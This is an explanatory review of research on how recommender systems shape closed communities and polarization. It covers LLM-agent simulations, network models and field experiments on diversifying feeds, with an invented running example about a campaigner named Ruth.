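In these simulations, an opinion is a number, so a polite explanation and an insult count as the same message if they take the same position. A language-model agent can also react to the wording. Researchers give the model a description of a person and some posts, ask what that person would do, and feed the answer back into the simulated platform.

*User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to study information cocoons in film recommendations. The 50 agents had interests, personalities and memories, and could search for films, chat and post to their friends. The recommender offered each agent five films at a time and retrained after every round. Over 50 rounds, the entropy of the recommended categories fell by about 8.5% from its peak.

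From round 20, the researchers replaced one of the five films with a random one, gave each agent one new friend with different interests, or did both. Each change raised entropy, the random film more than the new friend, and doing both raised it the most. Replacing three films raised entropy by 31% compared with replacing one, and replacing all five raised it by 53%. The agents' satisfaction fell as the recommendations became more random.

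The comparison favours random films because the measured list includes them. When all five films are random, entropy is high whatever the agents do. A new friend can raise entropy only by getting an agent to choose different films, which changes what the recommender learns. The smaller gain from new friends is therefore better evidence that an intervention can change users' choices.

The agents also became less believable over time. Human judges mostly rated their chats and posts above 4 out of 5 in the early rounds, but every rating was below 4 after 15 rounds. The cocoon test ran for more than three times as long.

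### Six interventions on a simulated political platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) looked at whom agents chose to follow in *Can We Fix Social Media?* They created 500 agents from a survey of American voters and let them post, repost and follow one another for 10,000 steps. Each agent saw ten posts at a time: five from accounts it followed and five popular posts from strangers. The agents sorted themselves by party, with only about 8% of follows crossing party lines. The E–I index, which compares links between groups with links inside them on the same −1 to 1 scale as community openness, averaged −0.84.

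Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes, with five runs of each:

| Intervention | Main result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | Followers and reposts were spread more evenly, but extreme users gained relatively more influence |
| Show less of what is already popular | Attention was somewhat more even, with no measurable effect on party sorting |
| Boost posts from the other party | Little change on any measure |
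| Boost posts that score high on empathy and reasoning ("bridging") | Slightly more follows across party lines and a weaker link between extremity and influence, but attention was more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | More following and reposting, with little change in party sorting |
| Hide users' biographies | Little change |

Boosting posts from the other party is the closest match to diversifying recommendations. Agents saw more opposing posts but still engaged mainly with their own side. If Ruth behaved like these agents, moving the engineer up her feed would change what she saw but little else.

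Bridging reduced party sorting the most, raising the E–I index to −0.74, which means about 13% of follows crossed party lines. Agents also followed fewer accounts overall, 5.9 on average instead of 6.9. The average agent had roughly 0.2 more cross-party follows and 1.2 fewer within its party, so part of the improvement came from agents following fewer people on their own side. One of the five runs without any intervention also scored −0.74, so ordinary variation between runs is large compared with the effect.

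Larooij and Törnberg made the interventions stronger than a real platform would accept, and treat the results as upper limits. The results are upper limits only if the agents respond as people would. A model told to play a committed Republican may stick to its party more rigidly than a real Republican would, in which case the simulation would understate what diversification can achieve.

They also conclude that because the problems appeared without complex recommendation algorithms, they may be rooted in how social media works. But half of each agent's feed consisted of strangers' posts picked for their popularity, which is a simple form of recommendation. The simulation therefore shows that agents can sort by party without a sophisticated algorithm, but recommendations may still play a part.

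### What agents come to think

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) measured opinions instead, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its 100 agents discussed remote work. In one version, a recommender added 200 links to the network's existing 250 or so before the discussion began. In the other, it left the links unchanged and showed each post to four extra agents. In both versions, the recommender matched agents either by shared contacts alone or by shared contacts and similar opinions.

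After 200 steps, polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, was 0.64 without recommendations. The recommenders raised it by 0.05 to 0.12, averaged over ten runs, partly because agents read more posts. When the researchers compared runs after the same number of exposures, the differences shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. New links and extra posts had broadly similar effects, so a platform can't assume that recommendations are harmless if they leave the network unchanged.

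The agents' reactions are relevant to diversification, although these recommenders were not designed to add variety. After reading a message from the other side, agents became more extreme in their existing view in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. They were most likely to change their opinion when the sender's opinion was 0.4 to 0.6 away from their own, and much less likely when the two were at opposite ends of the scale.

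Tone also affected how agents responded. The researchers gave agents a post from the other side about the benefits of remote work. When the tone was neutral, 53% moved towards the sender. When the post also said that anyone who disagreed wasn't paying attention, only 27% did. If people react in the same way, a diversifying recommender should choose outside posts by tone and distance from the user's view, as well as by which side they come from.

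### Which findings survive a change of model, prompt or network

Language-model agents may respond to details irrelevant to the question under study. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. They gave agents the same strategic personality either in a plain paragraph or as a descriptive bulleted list. The list lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. The gap between the two formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

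Their echo-chamber simulation was less erratic. It measured how often 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation interacted with their own side. How much agents could remember and how often they were active made no significant difference, but the starting network did. A modest increase in homophily raised the share of same-side interactions from 46% to 54%. Giving the best-connected positions to supporters or opponents of regulation changed the strength of the echo chamber, but one formed in every case. Increasing the feed from five posts to ten made it slightly stronger. Ye and colleagues did not vary the format of the personality descriptions in this simulation, so it is unknown whether the format would matter as much here as in the game.

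A replication tests diversification more directly. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, rebuilt the simulation from *Decoding Echo Chambers* (2025) and changed one part at a time. In networks with a few highly connected users, their results were close to the original. Polarization rose by 0.590 (originally 0.584) and NCI by 0.579 (originally 0.670). Results for other types of network matched less well.

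When agents saw opposing or random opinions instead of similar ones, polarization fell sharply, but NCI did not clearly fall. This is possible because NCI does not depend on how far apart opinions are. Larooij and Törnberg found that boosting opposing posts did little, but they measured follows and engagement by agents with a fixed party, while Sarangi and colleagues measured the opinions of agents that could change them. The findings may not conflict, because exposure could shift what agents think without changing whom they follow.

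Some results depended on the language model. In a version of the simulation that resembled Twitter, agents using GPT-4o-mini ended with an NCI of 0.41. When Sarangi and colleagues replaced the model with the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, NCI was −0.11. The agents' opinions still changed but no longer resembled their neighbours' opinions, so there was no echo chamber by that measure. With GPT-4o-mini, giving agents a simpler memory cut NCI to 0.19, and removing the reminder of their past decisions as well cut it to 0.12.

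A limit on activity can also hide a recommender's effect. In another of their tests, agents could take up to 12 actions per turn, and a personalised feed seemed to produce no more activity than a chronological one. When the limit was raised to 20, agents took 16.9 actions with the personalised feed and 15.6 with the chronological one. Both figures are implausibly high for someone who has seen only ten posts. When the researchers told agents to behave more realistically, activity dropped to about two actions and the difference between feeds narrowed or disappeared.

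The main findings have had very uneven testing:

| Finding | Changes it survived | Where it failed or remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders based on similarity tighten a homophilous group | Two opinion rules and four recommenders | Little effect once the network is segregated |
| Suggesting people with different opinions loosens a group | Two opinion rules | Untested when users drop dissimilar contacts |
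| Language-model agents form like-minded neighbourhoods | Three language models in the political simulation; several changes to memory in the replication | Failed with Qwen3.5-4B in the replication |
| Recommending similar people raises polarization | Most combinations of three language models and four topics; two types of network | Smaller when agents read the same number of posts; prompts stayed the same |
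| Boosting opposing posts hardly changes whom agents follow | None reported | Larooij and Törnberg repeated only the version without interventions on other models |

The findings about how groups become closed are therefore better supported than the findings about how to open them. Ye and colleagues argue that claims about interventions need the strictest checks, because platforms might act on them, but the checks on simulated interventions have so far been among the weakest.

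Agreement between simulations would still not show that people behave like the agents. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Meta, is one of the few papers to compare agents with people. It gave 13,835 agents real posts from X and tested three ways of increasing their exposure to verified news. Moving news higher in the feed increased engagement more than adding news stories or attaching a celebrity's name. The researchers compared the effect of adding news with results from a similar study of human users and found similar gains for each unit of added news. This is useful support for simulating what people click on, but the comparison covers only one of the three interventions and does not test whether members of a closed group would keep an unfamiliar contact or change their minds.

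## Simulated users: what happens to the other communities

Simulation studies rarely report what happens to untargeted groups. Most give every user the same recommender and publish averages for the whole network, so a gain in a closed group can hide a loss elsewhere. One study changes recommendations in a single closed community and reports results separately for a community where they were not changed. Others follow effects over time or compare majorities with minorities, which helps show how outsiders might gain or lose.

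### Treating only one community

Yang and Shi (2025), in *Mining and Intervention of Social Networks Information Cocoon Based on Multi-Layer Network*, built their simulation from an argument about the film *Moon Man* on the Chinese platform Weibo. They kept 775 comments from one five-hour period and labelled each as negative, neutral or positive about the film. They then linked the users in two layers, one based on replies and the other on similar wording.

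An algorithm divided the users into three communities. One was 78% negative, one was about two-thirds positive, and the third had roughly equal shares of the three attitudes. Yang and Shi judged the negative and positive communities likely to be information cocoons, but treated only the negative one.

Their intervention reduces the exposure of the most influential users' views and puts opposing or neutral views in their place. In the negative community, 14 of the 15 most influential users were negative. Yang and Shi tested doses from 5% to 25% of users and ran the simulation for 50 rounds each time. In each round, attitudes spread along the reply links. The chance that a positive view reaches a user with $N$ positive contacts is

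$$\lambda = 1-(1-\gamma\alpha)^{N}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 1.5 for users who are currently open to influence and 1 for everyone else. With two positive contacts, the chance is 51% for an ordinary user and 70% for an open one. Openness itself spreads through the layer of similar users.

In the treated community, negative attitudes fell and positive ones rose, more so at larger doses. In the mixed community, which received no treatment, Yang and Shi saw "no apparent changes". They plot both results without stating effect sizes. They report nothing for the positive community, although it was the other likely cocoon. When they varied the share of stubborn users from 10% to 50%, negative attitudes in the mixed community declined moderately as the dose rose, so the spillover was probably small but not zero.

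The simulation was likely to show little spillover because attitudes spread only through replies, and the algorithm looks for communities with few links between them. Yang and Shi take the lack of change in the other communities as evidence that the algorithm separated the communities well. The simulation also has no recommender that learns from users, so it leaves out pooled training and shared pools of content. Treated users can change other people's feeds through both, according to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026).

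Percentages can also stay stable while individuals change their minds, as when 30 members of the mixed community switch from positive to negative and 30 others switch the other way. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) showed that a recommender can shift individual opinions considerably while the overall distribution looks unaltered. A study of spillover should therefore count how many outsiders changed their views, as well as how many hold each view at the end.

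The gain inside the treated community is partly automatic, because the substituted views appear to count towards the result. If the platform replaced the negative views of a fifth of the members, the negative share would drop from 78% to 58% even if no member persuaded another.

### Effects that appear later

An intervention may still change the network for people who join after the platform stops it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, using a network that starts with two communities of 50 people and gains five newcomers per round. Each newcomer considers 100 people at random and tends to link to similar ones, then considers 100 friends of those new contacts and links to each with a probability of 5%. During a set period, the platform also suggests contacts to everyone, and users accept half of the suggestions. The researchers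 varied the length of this period and compared each run with one without a recommender.

They tested two recommenders, one that suggests similar people and one that picks friends of friends at random:

| Recommender | While it runs | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Similar people | More links stay inside communities, and contacts become more unequal | The communities gradually reopen, but contacts become still more unequal |
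| Friends of friends | More links cross between communities, and contacts become more equal | The extra mixing fades, and contacts become more unequal than they would have been without the recommender |

Inequality rises later because people who join after the recommender has run never get the extra contacts that existing users collected from it. As more people join, the well-connected users become a shrinking minority. The delayed rise is smaller if users drop an old contact whenever they accept a new one. A platform that measured inequality only during the friend-of-friend trial would record an improvement and miss the later harm to people who had not yet joined.

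Accepted suggestions also lead to further links that the platform didn't suggest. If Ruth accepts the grid engineer as a contact, a newcomer who then befriends Ruth may meet the engineer through her. These indirect links made up a larger share of newcomers' friend-of-friend links the longer the intervention lasted, and the share stayed at that level after it ended. About a third of ordinary friend-of-friend links crossed between communities. Among the indirect links, the proportion was higher with the friend-of-friend recommender and lower with the similarity recommender, so the recommender's bias carried over to newcomers' links. When Zhang and colleagues removed the indirect links, the network returned to its natural course faster.

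Friend-of-friend suggestions opened communities here, although they tended to close them in the work on polarization. One likely reason is that about 40% of the links touching each community in the starting network led outside it, so many friends of friends were outsiders. By contrast, nearly all of Ruth's friends of friends are campaigners. The recommender also ignored how many contacts two people shared. Favouring people with many shared contacts would tend to keep users inside their own cluster.

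Zhang and colleagues also simulated the experiments a platform might run to measure these effects. They applied a recommender to one part of the network, left the other alone and corrected the comparison for interference, but the estimates still overstated how much the similarity recommender closed communities and understated how much the friend-of-friend recommender opened them. In most settings the errors grew with time. A before-and-after comparison is unbiased if the measure would have stayed steady without the recommender, as the separation between these communities would have. It can mislead if the measure was already changing. For example, the similarity recommender made people's contacts more likely to know one another, but the before-and-after comparison indicated the opposite.

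### Broader individual diets and more similar audiences

A recommender can give each person a broader range of content while making different people's consumption more alike. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, separate the two with a scale on which each item has a genre, $g$, and each user has a preferred genre. They calculate the average genre $\mu_j$ and the variance of genres $\sigma_j^2$ for everything user $j$ consumes. Diversity between users is the variance of the averages, and diversity within users is the average of the variances. Their measure of the filter bubble effect is the ratio

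$$\frac{\text{diversity between users}}{\text{diversity within users}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_j)}{E[\sigma_j^2]}$$

Suppose Ruth prefers items near 10, Tom prefers items near −10, and the biggest hits lie near 0. Each of them watches three items:

| | Ruth's items | Tom's items | Between users | Within users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 8, 9, 10 | −10, −9, −8 | 81 | 0.67 | 121.5 |
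| Pushed towards the hits | 0, 1, 2 | −2, −1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Pushed towards a wide range | −8, 1, 10 | −10, −1, 8 | 1 | 54 | 0.02 |

Pushing both Ruth and Tom towards the hits nearly eliminates the filter bubble by this measure, but what each of them consumes is as narrow as before. Their average tastes end up close together whether they are pushed towards the hits or given a wide range, but only the wide range gives them more variety.

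In the simulation, 1,000 users each pick one item per round for 100 rounds, from a pool that starts with ten items and gains five more each round. An item's value to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's preference. Users don't know the quality or the distance exactly, so they combine their own rough impressions with a signal from the recommender.

Three of the recommenders based their suggestions on past consumption, as many real ones do. All three made users more alike but barely changed the average variety of what each user consumed. Most users had tastes near the middle of the scale, so items there collected the most views and the recommender promoted them further. Users with unusual tastes moved towards the middle and consumed a wider range of items, while mainstream users consumed a narrower range. If members of a closed group have unusual tastes,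 a recommender could therefore widen the range they consume while narrowing everyone else's, and an average over all users would show no change.

Anwar and colleagues propose two remedies. Binned recommendation compares an item's popularity only with that of other items in its genre:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\text{item's views} - \text{genre's average views}}{\text{standard deviation of views in the genre}}$$

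Suppose wind-power videos average 100 views with a standard deviation of 100, and football videos average 9,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. A wind-power video with 300 views scores 2 because it is two standard deviations above its genre's average, while a football video with 10,000 views scores 1. Scoring items this way directs users to the best-liked items in every genre instead of the biggest hits overall. In the simulation, individual users consumed a much broader range of items, although users' averages still moved closer together.

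Skewed top pick recommendation promotes items that are both good and far from the middle. Mainstream users then explored niches on both sides, while users with unusual tastes stayed close to what they already liked. Diversity rose on average both within and between users, but the broadening was mostly outside the niche groups. Binned recommendation is the better choice for a platform that wants to open a closed group, because it broadens what every user consumes. Neither test shows much about how other communities would fare as authors, because the model includes no creators who could gain or lose an audience.

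### Which group gets seen

Recommenders can also change how often members of one group are shown to another. In earlier simulations that Zhang and colleagues review, recommendations gave extra exposure to whichever group kept more to itself, even if that group was a minority. Their own similarity recommender also gave the minority extra exposure in a network where the minority kept to itself and the majority, 60% of users, linked mostly to the minority.

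The friend-of-friend recommender had the opposite effect, raising the majority's visibility more than the minority's and making the minority less inward-looking. Majority members in this network already know many of the minority people their contacts know, so the strangers two steps away from them are more often from the majority.

In *Authenticity and exclusion*, Akpinar and Fazelpour (2024) studied recommendations of posts instead of contacts. They simulated 1,000 researchers on a platform, 200 of them from a minority group. Both groups are equally interested in professional topics, but outside work the majority prefers "mainstream" topics and the minority "marginal" ones. Minority members follow half of their own group, majority members follow 40% of theirs, and everyone follows 10% of the other group. The recommender picks posts from followed accounts by topic and by the strength of the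 tie between the two users, which depends on shared contacts, similar interests and past interactions. Akpinar and Fazelpour modelled it on RealGraph, a part of Twitter's ranking software.

The simulation's settings imply roughly how a recommender that picked followed accounts' posts at random would have done, which helps to separate its effect from that of the network:

| | Random choice (rough calculation) | Simulated recommender |
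|---|---|---|
| How often minority members' professional posts get recommended, relative to the majority's | 75% | 72% |
| Share of the minority's professional recommendations that go to majority users | 30% | 15% |
| Minority authors' share of marginal-topic posts recommended to majority users | 20% | 5% |

By this calculation, the minority's lower overall visibility comes mostly from who follows whom. The recommender mainly affects who sees the posts, halving the share of professional recommendations that reach the majority. The gap also grew over time, because past interactions strengthened ties inside each group and those ties led to more recommendations. It did not grow when the recommender chose posts at random or by topic alone.

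The result for marginal topics matters most for diversification. Minority members wrote about half of all posts on these topics, but almost all the posts on them that majority members saw were by other majority members. If the same happened in Ruth's group, outsiders might see many posts about wind farms and almost none by campaigners. Counting topics would not reveal this, so a platform that wants outsiders to hear from a closed group has to check who wrote the posts.

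The recommender also gave more exposure to minority members who resembled the majority. Their professional posts were recommended to the majority somewhat more often if they had stronger interests in mainstream topics (a correlation of 0.14), and less often if they had stronger interests in marginal topics (−0.23). The simulation kept the network fixed and included no diversity intervention, so it describes only the conditions an intervention would meet.

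### When outside contact lines up local disputes

In most of these models, more contact between groups makes the network less divided. Törnberg's *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) presents a model with the opposite result. In this model, digital media divide society by connecting people beyond their local surroundings, even though every interaction makes two people more alike.

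The model extends one that the political scientist Robert Axelrod developed to explain how culture spreads. *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics* (2025) describes agents that prefer to interact with similar agents and adopt attributes from them. When they interact locally, each place develops its own mix of views, which cuts across party lines. The university's press release, republished by India Education Diary as *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think*, gives the example of a Mississippi Republican who may have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican.

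Suppose two villages each have 50 supporters of the Red party and 50 of the Blue party. In one village everyone opposes wind farms because of the noise, and in the other everyone supports them because of the rent, so you can't predict a person's view of wind power from their party. Then everyone goes online and meets supporters of their own party from the other village. Because they already agree on politics, they copy each other's views on other subjects. If this continues until all Reds oppose wind farms and all Blues support them, there are still 100 people on each side, but the dispute now follows party lines and both villages are divided over it.

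A measure of how widely opinions are spread would be the same in both situations. The harm Törnberg describes is the loss of cross-cutting ties. If Reds and Blues disagree about wind power, schools and taxes all at once, they have few issues left to agree on. This can increase affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own political side and the other side. In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), Törnberg compares the internet not to an echo chamber but to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where separate groups form and come into conflict.

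A later modeling paper, *An Investigation into the Causal Mechanism of Political Opinion Dynamics* (2025), suggests that if outside contact arrives before a local community has developed shared views, the community may never develop them, and its members may align with distant groups instead. This complicates the advice to intervene before a group closes, since early contact could prevent a harmless local community from forming as well as an insular one.

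Törnberg's model shows that this mechanism is possible, not that it explains polarization on any particular platform. Still, it suggests that it matters which outsiders a platform introduces. If X connects Ruth with wind-farm opponents from other counties, she meets people beyond her village who already resemble her, and that kind of contact drives sorting in the model. A neighbour who disagrees with her about wind power but shares her worries about the local school might be a better introduction, because that tie would connect people on opposite sides of the dispute.

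### Dose, targeting and duration

A platform can change how much it diversifies recommendations (dose), whose recommendations it changes (targeting) and for how long (duration). On the invented platform with 100 closed-group members and 900 outsiders, giving each member three more outside posts a day moved 300 places, and retraining then sent outsiders 180 extra posts from the closed group. If the spillover is always proportional to the number of places moved, other designs would give these daily averages:

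| Design | Gain inside: extra outside posts per member | Change outside: extra closed-group posts per outsider |
|---|---|---|
| One extra post for every member | 1 | 0.07 |
| Three extra posts for every member | 3 | 0.20 |
| Three extra posts for the 50 most closed members | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| Six extra posts for the 50 most closed members | 3 | 0.20 |
| Three extra posts from the other group for everyone (before retraining) | 3 | 3.00 |

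If the change outside were plotted against the gain inside, the four targeted designs would lie on a straight line. The rollout to everyone would lie far above it, with the same gain inside as two of the targeted designs but 15 times the change outside. Under this assumption, changing the duration would also only move a design along the line, since one extra post a day for 30 days adds up to the same totals as three a day for ten. A platform could therefore improve the trade-off only by restricting treatment to the closed group, or where real effects depart from the straight line.

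The models differ on how the effect changes with the dose. A small dose for many members works better under Chitra and Musco's formula, whereas a large dose works better under Piao's model because of its thresholds. Yang and Shi found that larger doses moved attitudes further, but they don't identify a point beyond which increasing the dose has no extra benefit. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) found that balancing diversity with personalisation counteracted the clustering of opinions when users also responded to posts their contacts shared. That suggests a partial dose may be enough if members pass outside content on, though the same sharing could carry it to people the platform didn't intend to reach.

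The number of users a platform targets depends on how like-minded a feed must be to qualify. In *Opening up echo chambers via optimal content recommendation*, Vendeville et al. (2022) found that about 5% of the party supporters they studied on Twitter followed accounts that shared only their own party's content, while about 30% had feeds that were more than 90% like-minded. Lowering the threshold from 100% to 90% would make the target group about six times as large. Yang and Shi acknowledge that they have no tested threshold for choosing which communities to treat, and that the choice relies on experience.

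The most closed users are also not necessarily the best to treat, because the platform has to consider what each would pass on to others. *Learning to target with network interference* (2026) explains that this requires estimates of spillover as well as direct effects, and that the number of unknowns becomes very large in a big population. With 1,000 users, there are 999,000 possible effects of one person's treatment on another. A platform could estimate effects between communities instead, but it would miss differences within them.

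The straight-line assumption is weakest for duration. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a longer intervention produced a larger share of indirect links, which newcomers kept forming after it ended. Thirty days of modest suggestions could therefore affect outsiders more than ten days of intensive ones, even if users accepted the same number. The start date may matter too. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) switched on a recommender after either 10 or 40 rounds. The choice changed the clustering of users' contacts by 10% in a network of 100 users and by 6% in one of 5,000. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether an early or a late start reduces clustering, so it is evidence that timing matters but not for any particular start date.

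### When change outside is harm or benefit

Whether a change in outsiders' feeds helps or harms them depends partly on which feed it is compared with. In Akpinar and Fazelpour's simulation, minority authors wrote 5% of the marginal-topic posts that the recommender showed to the majority, compared with about 20% under random choice from the same accounts. If an intervention raised their share to 10%, the change would be a spillover compared with today's feed, but it would also correct part of the recommender's bias by moving the share closer to 20%.

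Outsiders may also disagree about the same change. The grid engineer may welcome new readers from Ruth's group, while the engineer's followers may not want campaign posts in return. Anwar and colleagues would decide case by case whether platforms should strengthen or weaken filter bubbles. They suggest that a news provider might want its readers both to have more in common and to see a broader range of views.

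Some harms would not show up in any one person's feed. In Törnberg's model, outsiders could see more varied posts and like the people they meet, and still end up in a society with fewer ties across party lines. To detect this, researchers would have to measure both how outsiders feel about the closed group and whether people's views on separate issues were becoming easier to predict from their party.

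None of these simulations includes abuse. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues point out that models with mathematical rules for opinions do not capture the effects of natural language. An outsider in such a model can change sides, but a group that has just discovered the outsider cannot insult them.

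## Field experiments that changed political exposure

In a field experiment, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen real users and compare those users with others whose feeds stay the same. The main experiments of this kind concern party politics in the United States. None specifically recruited members of closed sub-networks, so their results may not fully apply to a group like Ruth's.

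### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

The closest test of making feeds less homogeneous ran on Facebook during the 2020 presidential election. Brendan Nyhan and co-authors, a team of academics and Meta employees, reported it in 2023 in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Each of the 23,377 participants had an equal chance of getting the ordinary feed or a changed one. From 24 September to 23 December, the changed feed pushed down all posts, political or not, from friends, groups and Pages that shared the participant's political leaning. Facebook pushed these posts down as strongly as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

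| Share of posts seen | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources that were neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From sources that repeatedly post misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

On a typical day, people with the changed feed saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143, a drop of about a third. Most of the replacements came from politically neutral sources, and people saw only about 16 more posts from the other side. Feeds draw mostly on accounts that users already follow, and few of those lean the other way. If Facebook ranked posts by Ruth's fellow campaigners lower, she would probably see more gardening posts before she saw anything by the grid engineer.

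Participants were also more likely to comment on or share each like-minded post they still saw, by 0.13 standard deviations (SD; 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.17), and more likely to click on or like it, by 0.04 SD (0.02 to 0.06). The SD measures how much people differ from one another, so even 0.13 is a small shift. For cross-cutting posts, the rate of clicks and likes fell by 0.06 SD (0.04 to 0.07), but the total number rose because people saw more of these posts.

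Nyhan and colleagues attribute the higher rate to people's tendency to seek out congenial content, but the ranking could also have produced it. A like-minded post that stayed near the top despite a strong demotion was probably one that Facebook expected the user to engage with, so the average like-minded post in the changed feed may have been more appealing.

Surveys after the election measured eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in partisan claims about the election, and none changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and a further test ruled out effects larger than 0.1 SD in either direction. The eighth outcome was how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology. Its estimate was 0.056 SD, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111, so if anything people became slightly more partisan.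 The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight outcomes.

The intervention did not have a larger effect on people whose feeds had been especially like-minded, which is the comparison most relevant to closed groups. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests. About one in five US Facebook users got more than 75% of their content from like-minded sources, so the experiment probably included several thousand such people. But a liberal whose liberal friends post mostly about football counts as having a like-minded feed, which is very different from belonging to a group whose members follow only one another.

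Nyhan and colleagues also caution that adding like-minded content could polarize people even if removing some does not depolarize them. They only reduced such content, for ethical reasons.

### Following the other side

Two earlier experiments gave people opposing content more directly. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted messages from politicians and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot moved slightly to the left, but the shift was so small that it could have been due to chance.

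In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Ro'ee Levy (2021) asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets whose politics they did not share. The subscriptions slightly improved people's feelings towards the other party but didn't change their political opinions. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) put the effect on feelings at 0.03 SD, which is just under one degree on a "feeling thermometer", a 0 to 100 rating of how warmly people feel towards a party.

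Both experiments resemble what happens when users accept a recommender's suggestions of whom to follow. Bail's participants heard from partisan figures through a bot, while Levy's heard from news outlets.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues later compared several ways of changing a feed in one experiment. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first 50 or so posts of their Facebook, X or Reddit feed to the researchers' server, which changed the list and returned it before the user saw it. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week. Each got either the platform's ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. The researchers chose two of the alternatives themselves and the other three through a competition.

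Uprank Bridging reorders posts and comments by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. Classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit score each quality. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic starts from the same average and subtracts points for hostility:

$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

Here $B$ is the bridging average, $P$ covers divisive persuasion such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and $T$ covers insults, threats and similar abuse. Suppose a campaigner tells a moving story about living near turbines and then calls the grid engineer a liar. The post scores 0.7 for bridging, 0.5 for divisive persuasion and 0.3 for abuse. The engineer's post on backup power scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Uprank Bridging puts the campaigner's post first. The penalties lower the campaigner's score to 0.30 and the engineer's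 to 0.45, so the engineer's post comes first.

Both of these re-rank posts regardless of which side they come from. If Ruth's feed contained only campaigners, they would show her the politest campaigners first. The other three bring in posts from outside.

Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of a feed with posts that a language model rates as ideologically surprising, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also selects posts where users probably agree with the source but not the message, or the reverse. It filters out outrage bait and strongly partisan posts.

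Diverse Approval replaces posts on political and social issues with others that a language model predicts an average Republican and an average Democrat would both find valuable. If such posts make up less than 15% of the feed, it adds more. The researchers did not systematically check the model's predictions against the judgments of real Republicans and Democrats.

Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets into the feed without removing anything. The added posts make up at most 15% of the feed and are matched to subjects the user already sees. A quarter of them come from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning outlets and half from centrist ones.

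Only Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic deliberately pushes down hostile posts, although the two rankers that replace political posts probably remove some as well. The effects were as follows, with an asterisk for results significant at the 5% level:

| Ranker | Affective polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
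| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

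All five estimates show a decrease in affective polarization, but they are too imprecise to show that any ranker worked better than another. The combined reduction is plausibly between 0.003 and 0.05 SD. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. On its own, that result is significant only at the 10% level. About half the reduction in the polarization index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and the rest from feeling warmer towards the other.

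The experiment lasted six months, but the final attitude survey took place in January, three to four months after the rankers started. Participants also averaged only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, and the extension could not change their feeds on phones. A platform that applied the same rankers everywhere might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested this.

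Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can reduce polarization without necessarily losing engagement. Total time across the three sites fell by about 0.19 minutes a day, a drop of roughly 2% that was not significant at the 5% level. But the combined figures for time may not represent all five rankers, because they are almost identical to the figures for the two Uprank rankers alone, and Diverse Approval had the opposite effect on X, where it cut use by half a minute a day.

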